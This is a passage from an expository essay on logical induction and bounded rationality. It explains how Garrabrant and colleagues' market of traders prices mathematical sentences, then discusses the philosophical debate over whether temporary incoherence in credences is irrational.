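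This gives a gradual method more freedom, and the troll example shows how the method should use it. Suppose a hundred implications have each lowered an agent's credence in A, and each conclusion has then turned out to be a theorem anyway. The agent should pay less attention to the next implication, but it can learn this only if it checks how its past reactions turned out. It also needs to notice patterns among sentences before it has proofs of them, as a person might after seeing the same property hold for a thousand numbers. And it needs to adjust its credences when a calculation finishes, even if nobody has announced a theorem. Logical induction does all of this, unlike Bayes' rule applied to Eisenstat's prior, and its credences converge for any computable order of proofs. It doesn't require every change in belief to come from conditioning, and instead lets many simple betting strategies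 compete to correct the agent's credences.

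## How logical induction passes consequences on step by step

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 70% in X means the agent will buy or sell any number of X shares at 70 cents each. The agent publishes a new list of prices every day. Many small programs, called traders, trade at these prices to make money, and the agent sets the prices so that no fast trader can profit forever at limited risk.

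A trader can find two inconsistent prices and trade on the difference without having a view on whether X is true. The prices can therefore come to satisfy many logical relationships even though each trader tracks only one simple pattern.

### What the market knows about logic

Facts enter the market through a deductive process, a program that releases a finite list of sentences each day, with each list containing the previous one. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, the list the proof-listing updater used. The prices for day n depend only on the lists released so far, so the agent can also add its observations to the lists as they come in.

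A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys propositional logic and makes everything on that day's list true. If Peano arithmetic refutes a sentence but the refutation isn't on the list yet, worlds in which the sentence is true remain plausible even though they are impossible.

Like an agent that conditions on proved facts, the algorithm treats a sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture as a single unit. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it receives only information of the kind "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true" and "sentence 8,517 is false".

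On any one day the market deals with finitely many sentences, so the algorithm can check every combination of their truth values. It can therefore work out at once any consequences of an observation that follow from the list by propositional logic and concern the sentences it is pricing. Anything that needs a further proof, such as the output of a long program, has to wait for the deductive process. Even the consequences the algorithm has worked out don't go straight into the prices.

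### Traders and exploitation

Each day, a trader names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy. The formula can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means the trader sells shares, receiving the price now and owing $1 per share if the sentence is true. The formulas combine prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero. A trader must write out its formulas for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

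The value of a trader's holdings depends on the world. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. It has lost $5 if A and B are both false, and gained $15 if both are true. If the deductive process then releases "A or B", at least one set of shares pays out in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least $5, even if no proof ever settles A or B separately.

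A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world that is plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent. After that it can't lose, and it gains another 50 cents every day.

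A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader (one that runs within the time limit above) exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. A trader can still take a million dollars from the agent without violating the criterion, provided that the trader's gains eventually level off.

Program d shows why the traders' time must be limited. For each day n, take a version of program d that computes the market's own day-n price for "this program outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the price is above 50 cents and 0 otherwise. A trader with enough time can run this program on day n, then sell the sentence if the price is above 50 cents and buy it otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way. If it waits for the deductive process to confirm each result before betting again, it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and its gains grow without limit.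 So for every computable market there is a computable trader that exploits it. The same argument shows that no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time, since this trader would then be efficient.

### From a list of traders to a list of prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion by giving one that does. It has four parts.

1. List every efficient trader. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes within a polynomial time limit, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a time limit instead. If the program doesn't produce valid formulas within its limit on some day, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and the trader in position k joins the market on day k.

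2. Cap each trader's losses. For a budget of b dollars, the algorithm works out how much money the trader has left in each plausible world. If the day's trade could lose more than that in any of them, the algorithm scales the whole trade down. For example, if the trader has 40 cents left in some world and its trade would lose 80 cents there, the algorithm halves the trade. Once the trader's original trades would have used up the budget in some world that was plausible at the time, this version of the trader stops for good.

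3. Add the traders together. Each trader comes in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the version of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Since each version can lose at most its budget, the combined trader can lose at most $2 in total.

4. Choose the prices. The algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader's trade on day n gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Over all days, the combined trader then gains less than $1.

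Suppose some efficient trader k exploited these prices. Its losses would be limited, so with a large enough budget b the cap would never affect it. The combined trader makes 1/2^(k+b) of the trades made by the version with budget b, and all its other parts together lose at most $2. The combined trader's gains would therefore be unlimited too, which contradicts the fact that they never reach $1. So no efficient trader exploits the prices.

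The proof also limits how much each trader can make. For the kth trader with a budget of b dollars, 1/2^(k+b) of its gains, minus $2, must be less than $1, so its gains are less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, that limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 8 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. A trader late on the list can still correct the prices eventually, but the agent may make an enormous number of mistakes first.

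In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues explain a similar construction in terms of a limited supply of money. The agent divides one dollar among all the traders, then looks for prices at which their combined trade is zero. At those prices, every share that one trader buys is sold by others, so money only moves between traders. The agent can find such prices only approximately, so it adds a little of its own money each day. The total it adds is finite, and no trader can win more than the market contains.

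### Why suitable prices exist

The prices depend on the trades, which in turn depend on the prices. Suppose a market in one sentence has two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first buys 2(0.9 − p) shares and the second buys 0.3 − p. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the combined trade is zero. This price is a compromise between 90 cents and 30 cents, closer to 90 because the first trader responds twice as strongly.

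If traders can switch abruptly between buying and selling as the price changes, there may be no price that keeps their possible gain small. Suppose the combined trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At any price below 50 cents it gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true, and at any other price it gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false. If it instead moves smoothly from buying at 49 cents to selling at 51 cents, then at some price in between it neither buys nor sells, so it gains nothing.

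The algorithm's trading formulas can express only continuous functions, which rules out abrupt changes. With many sentences, each trade may depend on all the prices, so finding a crossing point for each sentence separately no longer works. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use Brouwer's fixed point theorem. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the theorem states that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is.

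The map adds to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If the map leaves a sentence's price unchanged, the combined trader must be making no trade in that sentence, buying at $1, or selling at $0. None of these can make money, so at the fixed point, where every price is unchanged, the combined trader cannot gain anything in any world.

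The fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm doesn't look for it directly. It tries one list of rational prices after another and checks the combined trader's largest possible gain at each. Because the trades vary continuously with prices, any prices close enough to the fixed point keep that gain below 1/2^n, so the search always ends. This continuity also lets the market put stable prices on sentences about its own prices.

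### The path of one observation

Suppose "X implies Y" is already on the list, and on day 100 the deductive process adds the observation X. Every world where X is false stops being plausible, and so does every world where Y is false, because X implies Y.

This changes what the traders' holdings are worth. Suppose one trader with a budget of $8 bought 10 shares of X at 70 cents each. Before the observation, its net worth was −$7 in some plausible worlds and $3 in others, so it had as little as $1 left to risk. Now its net worth is $3 in all of them and it has $11 to risk, so it can place larger bets on Y or on something unrelated.

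Another trader sold 10 shares of X at 70 cents. It stood to gain $7 if X was false and lose $3 if X was true, and now it has lost $3 for certain. Its cap doesn't get tighter, because the cap already allowed for the worlds in which X was true. An observation can only remove worlds, so on the day it arrives it can loosen a cap but never tighten one. But this trader can no longer win its money back, and if it keeps selling X, it will use up its budget.

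The algorithm then searches for prices as usual. It has no rule that sets the price of X to $1, and X itself may still cost less on the day of the observation. The price rises because the list of traders includes programs that buy X every day from day 100 onwards, and after the observation these programs can't lose. They make money as long as X costs noticeably less than $1, and since their total gains are limited, the price must approach $1. Other traders do the same for Y.

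The lamp example takes more steps. Suppose the agent observes that the dial reads d. It already knows that the lamp is green if program d outputs 0 and red if it outputs 1. The algorithm treats "program d outputs 0" as another unit, so worlds with a green lamp and worlds with a red one both stay plausible. A trader that bets on green can still lose, so its cap must still allow for that possible loss. The worlds with the wrong colour disappear only when the deductive process releases a proof of the program's output. The prices of "green" and "red" then start to adjust as the price of Y did.

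Each day, the algorithm sets prices only for the finitely many sentences that the combined trader might buy or sell, and every other sentence has a default price of zero. A consequence that no trader has mentioned yet can therefore have a credence of 0, however short its proof.

### Selling X to buy Y

The implication constrains the prices even before the agent observes X. Since Y is true whenever X is, a Y share should cost at least as much as an X share. Suppose instead that an X share costs 70 cents and a Y share costs 50 cents.

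A trader can sell 0.2 shares of X for 14 cents and buy 0.2 shares of Y for 10 cents, which leaves it with 4 cents. If X and Y are both true, it owes 20 cents on X and receives 20 cents on Y. If both are false, it owes and receives nothing. If only Y is true, it receives 20 cents. The trader would lose money only if X were true and Y false, and the list rules that out. It therefore gains at least 4 cents in every remaining case.

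The trader traded 0.2 shares because the gap between the prices was 0.2. In general, for a gap of g, it sells g shares of X and buys g shares of Y, and it does nothing if Y costs at least as much as X. This rule is continuous, as the market requires, and the trader gains at least g² dollars a day. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same device to trade a sentence against its double negation, making the size of the trade equal to the difference in price.

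The trader's total gain is limited, so the sum of g² over all days is finite and the gap must shrink to zero. Suppose this trader is tenth on the list and starts only once the implication is known. It can never lose, so the cap on its $1 version never takes effect, and that version gains less than $6,144. A gap of 10 cents or more gives it at least one cent a day, so after it joins the market there can be at most 614,400 such days, or almost 1,700 years' worth. The bound doesn't determine when those days occur, so the gap could stay below 10 cents for a century and then rise above it for a week.

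The gap can last because other traders spend money keeping it open. Suppose the market contains only this trader, tenth on the list, and a stubborn one, third on the list, that values X at 70 cents and Y at 50. When X costs x dollars and Y costs y, the stubborn trader buys 0.7 − x shares of X and 0.5 − y shares of Y. If r is the stubborn trader's weight divided by the tenth trader's, their weighted trades in X and in Y both sum to zero when the gap is 0.2r/(r + 2) dollars. At the start, r is 128, so the gap is 19.7 cents.

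At these prices the stubborn trader buys a little X and sells a little Y every day, and it would lose most if Y were true and X false. Each time its possible loss in that case grows by another dollar, one more of its versions stops and its weight halves. The other trader never loses, so it keeps its full weight. Ignoring the small errors in the price search, the gap changes like this:

| Stubborn trader's largest possible loss | Days so far | Gap between X and Y |
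|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 19.7 cents |
| $2 | 819 | 18.8 cents |
| $4 | 1,039 | 16.0 cents |
| $6 | 1,109 | 10.0 cents |
| $8 | 1,141 | 4.0 cents |
| $10 | 1,164 | 1.2 cents |

The gap barely changes for more than two years, then nearly closes within a few months. Someone who saw only the prices on day 800 might conclude that the agent would never account for the implication. A real logical inductor has many more traders, whose bets can lengthen or shorten the delay.

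If Y also implies Z, a different trader trades on the gap between the prices of Y and Z, with its own place on the list and its own opposing traders. Another trader may compare X with Z directly. Consequences reach the prices in no fixed order, and a remote consequence can affect them before a nearby one if the trader that tracks it is early enough on the list.

### Prices that run ahead of proofs

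So far, the prices have followed the deductive process, which an agent that listed proofs would also do, and more simply. The main advantage of logical induction is that its prices can also reflect consequences that the deductive process has not yet reached.

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program on n and writing down what happens. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run for input n takes until day 2^n. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are.

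The prices of sentences in the sequence must eventually stay high, because otherwise a patient trader could exploit the market. Whenever the current sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents, the trader buys a share, waits until the deductive process proves the sentence, and then looks for another cheap one. Each purchase gains at least 5 cents and the trader never has more than a dollar at risk, so its profits would grow without limit if cheap sentences kept turning up. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before he could verify them.

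Something similar holds for halting. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of programs that all halt, the price of "program n in the sequence halts" on day n approaches $1, even if the programs take far too long to run. If the sequence instead contains only programs that never halt, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches $0 for any computable function f, including 2^n and functions that grow much faster. So even if the agent never becomes certain that a particular program runs forever, it learns not to expect such programs to halt within any time bound it can compute.

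These results do not let the agent solve the halting problem or defeat program d. They apply to sequences whose members are all provable, or to programs that all behave in the same way, and they hold for large enough n. The day-n price of any one sentence, such as one about the lamp's colour when the dial reads d, may be badly wrong.

### Running time and other limits

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. To try every price from 0.001 to 1.000, in steps of 0.001, for 20 sentences, it would have to check 10^60 lists of prices. For each list, it may have to check about a million combinations of truth values. The formula that caps a trader's losses has a term for each plausible combination, so its length can also grow exponentially with the number of sentences. These three exponential factors multiply. The permitted gain also halves every day, so the search generally needs smaller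 and smaller price steps.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for the algorithm, but they note that it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, which their definition leaves open. The traders don't have to be limited to polynomial time. Slower-growing time limits would give a faster agent that recognises fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long the agent spends on each day's prices and how quickly the prices settle, and they leave the form of that trade-off as an open problem.

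As with any other method, no program can compute a deadline by which a logical inductor's prices will be accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that this holds even if the deadline has to cover only theorems and not refutable sentences. They use the fact that the price of a sentence without a proof never settles at $1, so a program with such a deadline could tell which sentences are theorems.

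The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. An agent could therefore report 50% for every sentence for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. I think this is the most serious limitation of logical induction as an account of good reasoning, since a real agent has only finitely many days in which to form beliefs. The usual reply is that the specific algorithm they construct behaves better than this, but its speed depends on the order of its traders, and the theory provides no basis for choosing an order.

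Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". They also note that the agent doesn't decide what to think about, so it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but practical methods that combine the forecasts of many experts use a similar idea. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their algorithm will lead to comparable methods for logical facts.

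### Choosing actions without pricing every sentence

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related approach for decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, such as whether to take a bet on a remote digit of pi, and doesn't need a credence in every sentence. In place of traders it has hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing every efficient hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to get, and follow those whose recommendations earn the promised reward.

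They show that a program can do this by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and eventually can't outbid the others. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances so that it can bid again. The program only has to find the highest bid, so it doesn't need to search for a fixed point.

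Consequences arrive gradually here too. Suppose the agent has observed X and can choose between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if Y is true. A hypothesis that takes account of X implying Y will recommend the ticket and promise $1. But if that hypothesis has only 30 cents, a rival that promises 50 cents for the safe option can outbid it, and the agent takes the 50 cents. The agent starts choosing the ticket once the better hypothesis has enough money to win the auction. Unlike a logical inductor, the agent learns how good an option is only by taking it, so it has to give up some rewards to find out which hypotheses to trust.

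## Inconsistency in the meantime, and whether it is irrational

Suppose an agent observes that the sky is blue or green, and knows that it can't be both. In its next report, its credence is 0.80 in "the sky is blue" and 0.25 in "the sky is green". A bookmaker can then sell it two tickets, one for 80 cents that pays $1 if the sky is blue and one for 25 cents that pays $1 if it is green. He takes in $1.05 and pays out at most $1, so he gains at least 5 cents. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's credences but together guarantee it a loss. If the agent thought the sky might be both colours, the same credences could be coherent, because it could give that possibility a credence of 0.05.

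A logical inductor can have such credences for a long time. Its criterion allows traders to profit from it as long as their gains eventually level off, so the sum can stay at 1.05, just as the gap between the prices of X and Y could persist in the last section.

Philosophers have long treated openness to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. Whether that is fair to an agent still working out what follows from its beliefs depends partly on what the agent will do later.

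### What a logical inductor guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their guarantees for every market that satisfies the criterion, not only for the one their algorithm produces. They assume that the background theory is consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the truth assignments that conflict with the theory.

The credence in every sentence converges (Theorem 4.1.1), even if the theory can neither prove nor refute it. Suppose the credence in "blue" fell below 0.70 and rose above 0.80 infinitely often. A trader could buy a ticket at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 10 cents each time without ever risking more than 70 cents. The agent may therefore change its mind many times, but the swings in its credence must eventually shrink toward zero.

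The limiting credences are coherent (Theorem 4.1.2). Theorems have limit 1, refutable sentences have limit 0, and if the theory proves that A and B cannot both be true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. The limits for "blue" and "green" must therefore add up to 1. If they added up to 1.05, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and then sell both tickets day after day.

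Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit could still be certain both that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until the day it finished running the program. They therefore also prove results about what an agent gets right in good time. These results take a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time and evaluate the agent's report on the nth sentence on day n.

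One of these is provability induction (Theorem 4.2.1), the last section's result about sequences of theorems whose prices approach $1 before their proofs arrive. If every sentence in the sequence is refutable, the credences approach 0 instead. The theorem is stated for sentence n on day n, but it also covers faster rates, because a program that can quickly write down the whole sequence can also write down every second sentence, or only sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The agent therefore eventually believes the theorems at a rate of two a day, and later believes theorem n² by day n.

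Theorem 4.2.3, persistence of knowledge, limits how far a credence that is right on day n can go wrong later. Suppose the limiting credences in a sequence of sentences approach a sequence of fractions that a program can compute in polynomial time. Then the largest distance between the credence in the nth sentence and the nth fraction, on day n or any later day, shrinks to 0 as n grows. For a sequence of theorems, this means that from some point on, the credence in the nth theorem is above 99% on day n and every day after. The result doesn't help with very remote digits of pi, because their limiting credences are all 0 or 1 and, as far as anyone knows, no fast program can compute which.

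Suppose the agent faces a new question about the sky every day, and the theory proves that on each day the sky is either blue or green but not both. Theorem 4.5.1 guarantees that the sum of the agent's day-n credences in the two answers for day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the agent never gets better at predicting the colour. The same holds for any fixed number of alternatives, exactly one of which is true.

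Theorem 4.5.5 extends this to other linear relationships between truth values, if a program can write them down in polynomial time and their coefficients stay within a fixed bound. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true. The agent learns to give each new group credences that add up to about 3, long before it can tell which three are true. Its credence in one sentence may drop to 0 when it refutes that sentence, and its credence in another may rise because that sentence follows from something likely, but the sum stays near 3.

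None of these theorems gives a date by which the errors must be small. No such date follows from the criterion, because any finite set of early reports may be arbitrary (Theorem 4.6.1). An agent that reported the limiting credences every day would be coherent from the start, but it would not be a logical inductor, because no program can compute those credences.

### Losing to someone who knows more

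The Dutch book argument for coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, Ellery Eells objected that de Finetti's version asks too much, because a bookmaker can run a Dutch book if he knows a single logical fact that the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent sells tickets for 10 cents that pay $1 if a certain far digit of pi is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy one and gain 90 cents in every logically possible situation.

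By this measure, the sensible credence of 1/10 leaves the agent worse off than its muddle about the sky, which cost it only 5 cents per pair of tickets. If every Dutch book revealed a fault, any doubt about a mathematical question that has a proof would be a fault. But the bookmaker who sells tickets on the sky uses only facts that the agent already has, while the one who buys the ticket on pi has done a calculation that the agent hasn't.

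### Coherence as an ideal that nobody reaches

Some philosophers accept that doubting a provable sentence is a fault, even when the doubt is unavoidable. In his 2004 book *Putting Logic in Its Place*, David Christensen defended coherence as an ideal for graded belief and denied that human limits count against it. Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that ideal rationality requires certainty in every logical truth. On his view, everyone has justification for that certainty, whether or not they can use it. Someone who doubts a difficult theorem may do well by ordinary human standards and still fall short of the ideal. The impossibility proof for programs would then show only that every computable agent falls short too.

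Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* discusses a more recent defence by Jennifer Carr, who argues that a theory which adjusts its demands to an agent's limits has to decide which limits count. People usually excuse poor memory or slow thinking, but not wishful thinking or a bias against strangers, although all of these may be equally hard to overcome. Carr thinks only convention separates the two groups. A standard for thinkers with unlimited computing power doesn't need to separate them.

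David Thorstad replied that we can draw the line at an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities that stay fixed over time. The architecture includes how much a person can hold in working memory, but not which beliefs are there at the moment. He accepts that what is rational then varies with the agent's abilities. Lopez-Wild adds that if coherence is the only standard, a careful planner and someone who consults tea leaves are both simply irrational, and neither can use the theory to work out how to improve.

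A more serious difficulty is that aiming at the ideal can make an agent's beliefs worse. Take the ten possible values of a far digit of pi. The only coherent credences are 1 for the true value and 0 for the other nine. An agent that doesn't know the digit can try to comply by picking a value and becoming certain of it. We can score its credences by adding up their squared differences from the truth values, so that a lower score is better. The agent scores 0 if it picked the right value and 2 if it didn't, so if it is right about one time in ten, it averages about 1.8. That is twice the score it would get by giving each value 1/10, which is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1², or 0.9.

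Defenders of the ideal can answer that it is a standard for evaluating beliefs, not advice. That answer is consistent, but it leaves open which incoherent credences an agent should prefer when it has to report something today.

### Norms that a program could follow

Ian Hacking's weaker standard of coherence was an early attempt at a norm that limited agents can meet. It counts a situation as possible until the agent knows enough to exclude it. Haim Gaifman developed a related idea in 2004, requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences and only with respect to proofs that stay inside that set. Both standards rule out the credences about the sky, since the agent knows that the colours exclude each other, and both allow 1/10 for the digit of pi. But they give little guidance on which credence to choose when several are allowed. An agent could satisfy either standard while being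 99% confident, for no reason, that the far digit is a 7.

Lopez-Wild proposes a standard between Carr's and Thorstad's, which requires an agent's credences and updates to be ones that a Turing machine could compute with no limit on time or memory. The standard is the same for everyone, whatever their abilities, but it respects the principle that "ought" implies "can". If no computable agent can meet a requirement, then no real agent is obliged to meet it. Lopez-Wild adds that this doesn't oblige anyone to violate the requirement.

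The main result concerns an old dispute about infinite lotteries. All the usual accounts of probability require finite additivity, so if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive alternatives. De Finetti rejected the extension because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Every number would need the same probability, and the total would then be either 0 or infinite, when it has to be 1. With finite additivity alone, each number can have probability 0 while the probability that some number wins is 1.

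Lopez-Wild argues that no program can compute a probability measure that is finitely but not countably additive. In the lottery, suppose the program receives a set of numbers as an endless list of facts, such as "it contains 0" and "it contains 1". If the set contains every number, its probability is 1, so the program must report a value above 1/2 after reading finitely many facts. But those facts are also true of the finite set that contains only the numbers mentioned so far. That set has probability 0, so the program would already have given a wrong answer for it. Lopez-Wild concludes that a bounded agent with coherent credences must have countably additive ones.

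This conclusion depends on how the program learns which set it has been given. A finite text can completely describe any set that eventually repeats, such as the even numbers, the multiples of 3, or all numbers except 5 and 12, by giving the repeating pattern and the exceptions. From that text, a program can easily compute the share of numbers that the pattern includes, which is 1/2 for the even numbers, 1/3 for the multiples of 3, and 0 for any single number. The shares of two sets that don't overlap add up to the share of their union, and the set of all numbers gets 1, so this is a fair lottery of the kind de Finetti wanted. The eventually repeating sets are also exactly the ones that Presburger arithmetic can define, so an agent with that decidable language could hold these credences. Agents with beliefs in sentences always receive finite texts, so the theorem restricts them less than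 it first seems to.

The principle behind Lopez-Wild's argument, that "ought" implies "can", also applies more widely than Lopez-Wild applies it. Lopez-Wild still holds that bounded agents should have coherent credences, which is reasonable for many collections of events. But no program can compute coherent credences for all sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem credence 1. If the principle is right, no real agent ought to have such credences.

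That doesn't excuse the agent with the blue and green sky. No program can avoid every inconsistency, but for any particular inconsistency, some program avoids it. A programmer could easily make the agent check that its credences in two known alternatives add up to 1. The impossibility therefore rules out a general duty to be coherent, but it leaves open many separate duties to avoid particular inconsistencies, each of which the agent could meet. To decide which of these duties it may neglect, we need to know how long each check takes and what else the agent could do with the time. Computability alone can't settle this, because a check that takes 10^170 steps is still computable.

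Lopez-Wild notes that nobody has worked out computable versions of the Dutch book theorem or of the accuracy-based theorems that defend coherence. It is also unclear which update rule should replace conditioning where it is uncomputable, or how to compare the candidates.

### How incoherent is too incoherent?

If some incoherence is unavoidable, it would help to measure it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane began doing this around 2000, using the rate at which an agent loses money. Because the bookmaker can always increase the total loss by selling more tickets, they divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the amount at stake. In the sky example, the agent pays $1.05 for the two tickets, and each ticket considered separately could lose its full price, so the amount at stake is $1.05. The guaranteed loss is 5 cents, so the rate is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, however many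 pairs the bookmaker sells. Dividing by the tickets' total face value of $2 instead gives 2.5%, so comparisons between agents need a common convention.

In her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel measures incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences and asks why it is good to be closer. If an agent has credences of 0.80 that the sky is blue and 0.25 that it is green, the nearest coherent pair by ordinary geometrical distance is 0.775 and 0.225. Moving there slightly improves the agent's accuracy whichever colour the sky is. The squared error falls from 0.1025 to 0.10125 if the sky is blue, and from 1.2025 to 1.20125 if it is green. Moving only part of the way also improves accuracy.

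Other ways of becoming coherent don't have this guarantee. Suppose the agent leaves green at 0.25 and lowers blue to 0.75. The credences now add up to 1, but if the sky is blue, the agent's score gets worse, from 0.1025 to 0.125. A slightly incoherent agent can therefore have better beliefs than a fully coherent one, and the way an agent repairs an inconsistency also matters.

These measures work poorly for provable sentences. For the far digit of pi, the only coherent credences are 1 for the true value and 0 for the others, so the distance from coherence is the distance from the truth. The squared distance is 0.9 for an agent that gives each value 1/10. It is 1 for an agent that gives all ten values 0, which is hardly any worse, and 0 for an agent that becomes certain of a value at random and happens to be right. Also, no program could compute such a measure for every sentence of arithmetic.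 If a program could compute how far a credence of 0.4 in "program n outputs 0" was from coherence, the result would be 0.6 if program n outputs 0 and 0.4 if it outputs 1, which would reveal the output in either case.

We can avoid this by measuring distance only from credences that are coherent given what the agent has already established, in the spirit of Hacking's standard. If the agent knows that exactly one of the ten values is right, giving each of them 1/10 is coherent. Giving them all 0 is incoherent, and so is giving 0.80 to blue and 0.25 to green. For finitely many sentences and a finite list of known facts, a program can find the nearest coherent credences, although this may take a very long time. The relative measure doesn't penalise the agent for proofs it hasn't found, but it also doesn't reward the agent for anticipating them, so it can't distinguish a good guess about an unproved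 theorem from a bad one.

### Changing one's mind without a plan

Orthodox Bayesians require an agent's credences to be coherent at any one time, and they also require the agent to change its credences only by conditioning on what it has learned. Richard Jeffrey rejected this second requirement and called his view radical probabilism. He mostly had uncertain observations in mind, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight, but his view also suits an agent whose credences change because it has thought more.

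The usual argument for conditioning is another Dutch book, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose an agent's credence is 50% for clouds this evening and 60% for rain tomorrow given clouds. But the agent intends to report only 50% for rain if it sees clouds, and the bookmaker knows this. Today he sells the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and is fully refunded if there are no clouds. He also pays the agent 5 cents for a promise to pay him 10 cents if there are no clouds.

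He ends up 5 cents ahead whether or not clouds appear. If they do, he buys the rain ticket back for 50 cents, so he gains 10 cents on the ticket and loses the 5 he paid for the promise. If they don't, he refunds the ticket and collects 10 cents on the promise that cost him 5.

The trick works only because he knows in advance which way the agent will depart from its conditional credence. If the agent were going to report 70% on seeing clouds, he would have needed to make the opposite trades, and the original ones would have lost him money. The argument therefore shows that an agent with a known plan for changing its mind should plan to condition, but it doesn't apply to an agent without such a plan.

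An agent about to do more thinking is usually in this position, like the person with an evening of calculations to check. It may know exactly which program it will run, and so have a definite rule for changing its beliefs, without yet knowing which beliefs the rule will produce.

Jeffrey's first departure from conditioning was a modest one that allowed for uncertain evidence. Suppose a quick test makes an agent 95% confident that some number N is prime, without proving it. Suppose also that the agent's credence in another claim B is 80% if N is prime and 30% if it isn't. If these conditional credences stay fixed, the new credence in B must be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 77.5%. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the test makes the agent certain.

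This rule can make the final credences depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose an agent has 40% credence that A and B are both true, 40% that both are false, and 10% in each of the two mixed cases. One hint raises B from 50% to 60%, which also raises A to 56%. A second hint then sets A to 60%, which raises B to about 62%. If the hints arrive in the other order, A ends at about 62% and B at 60%. The agent can avoid this by recording the strength of each hint instead of the credence it produces. If each hint multiplies the odds by 3/2, both A and B end at about 66% in either order. This is useful for an agent that thinks step by step, since its calculations may finish in an arbitrary order.

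Radical probabilism also permits changes in the conditional credences themselves, which we can call fluid changes. For example, many mathematicians would have trouble saying now what they would believe about the rest of their subject if they saw a convincing proof that P equals NP. They would have to think about it, and their present conditional credences are only a rough guide to what they would conclude.

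Fluid changes are still constrained, because some Dutch books don't require a known plan. Suppose an agent's credence in X is 70%, but it expects its credence tomorrow to be 60% on average. The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on X for 70 cents, and pays it 60 cents for a promise to give him tomorrow's price of an X ticket, whatever that turns out to be. Tomorrow he uses that money to buy back the ticket. He keeps 10 cents without needing to know whether the price would rise or fall. The agent's credence today should therefore equal the credence it expects to have tomorrow, on average, even if it has no idea which way its credence will move.

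An orthodox Bayesian can object that a bookmaker with a faster computer could run the agent's program ahead of time, see where its credences are going, and place the bets on rain after all. This is correct, but the same bookmaker could also compute a remote digit of pi and beat any agent still unsure about it. As program d showed in the last section, every computable market can be exploited by some computable trader, so agents that condition are not safe either. All computable agents can lose to a bookmaker who computes further ahead, so this can't be what is wrong with fluid changes. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this problem by counting only traders that run in polynomial time.

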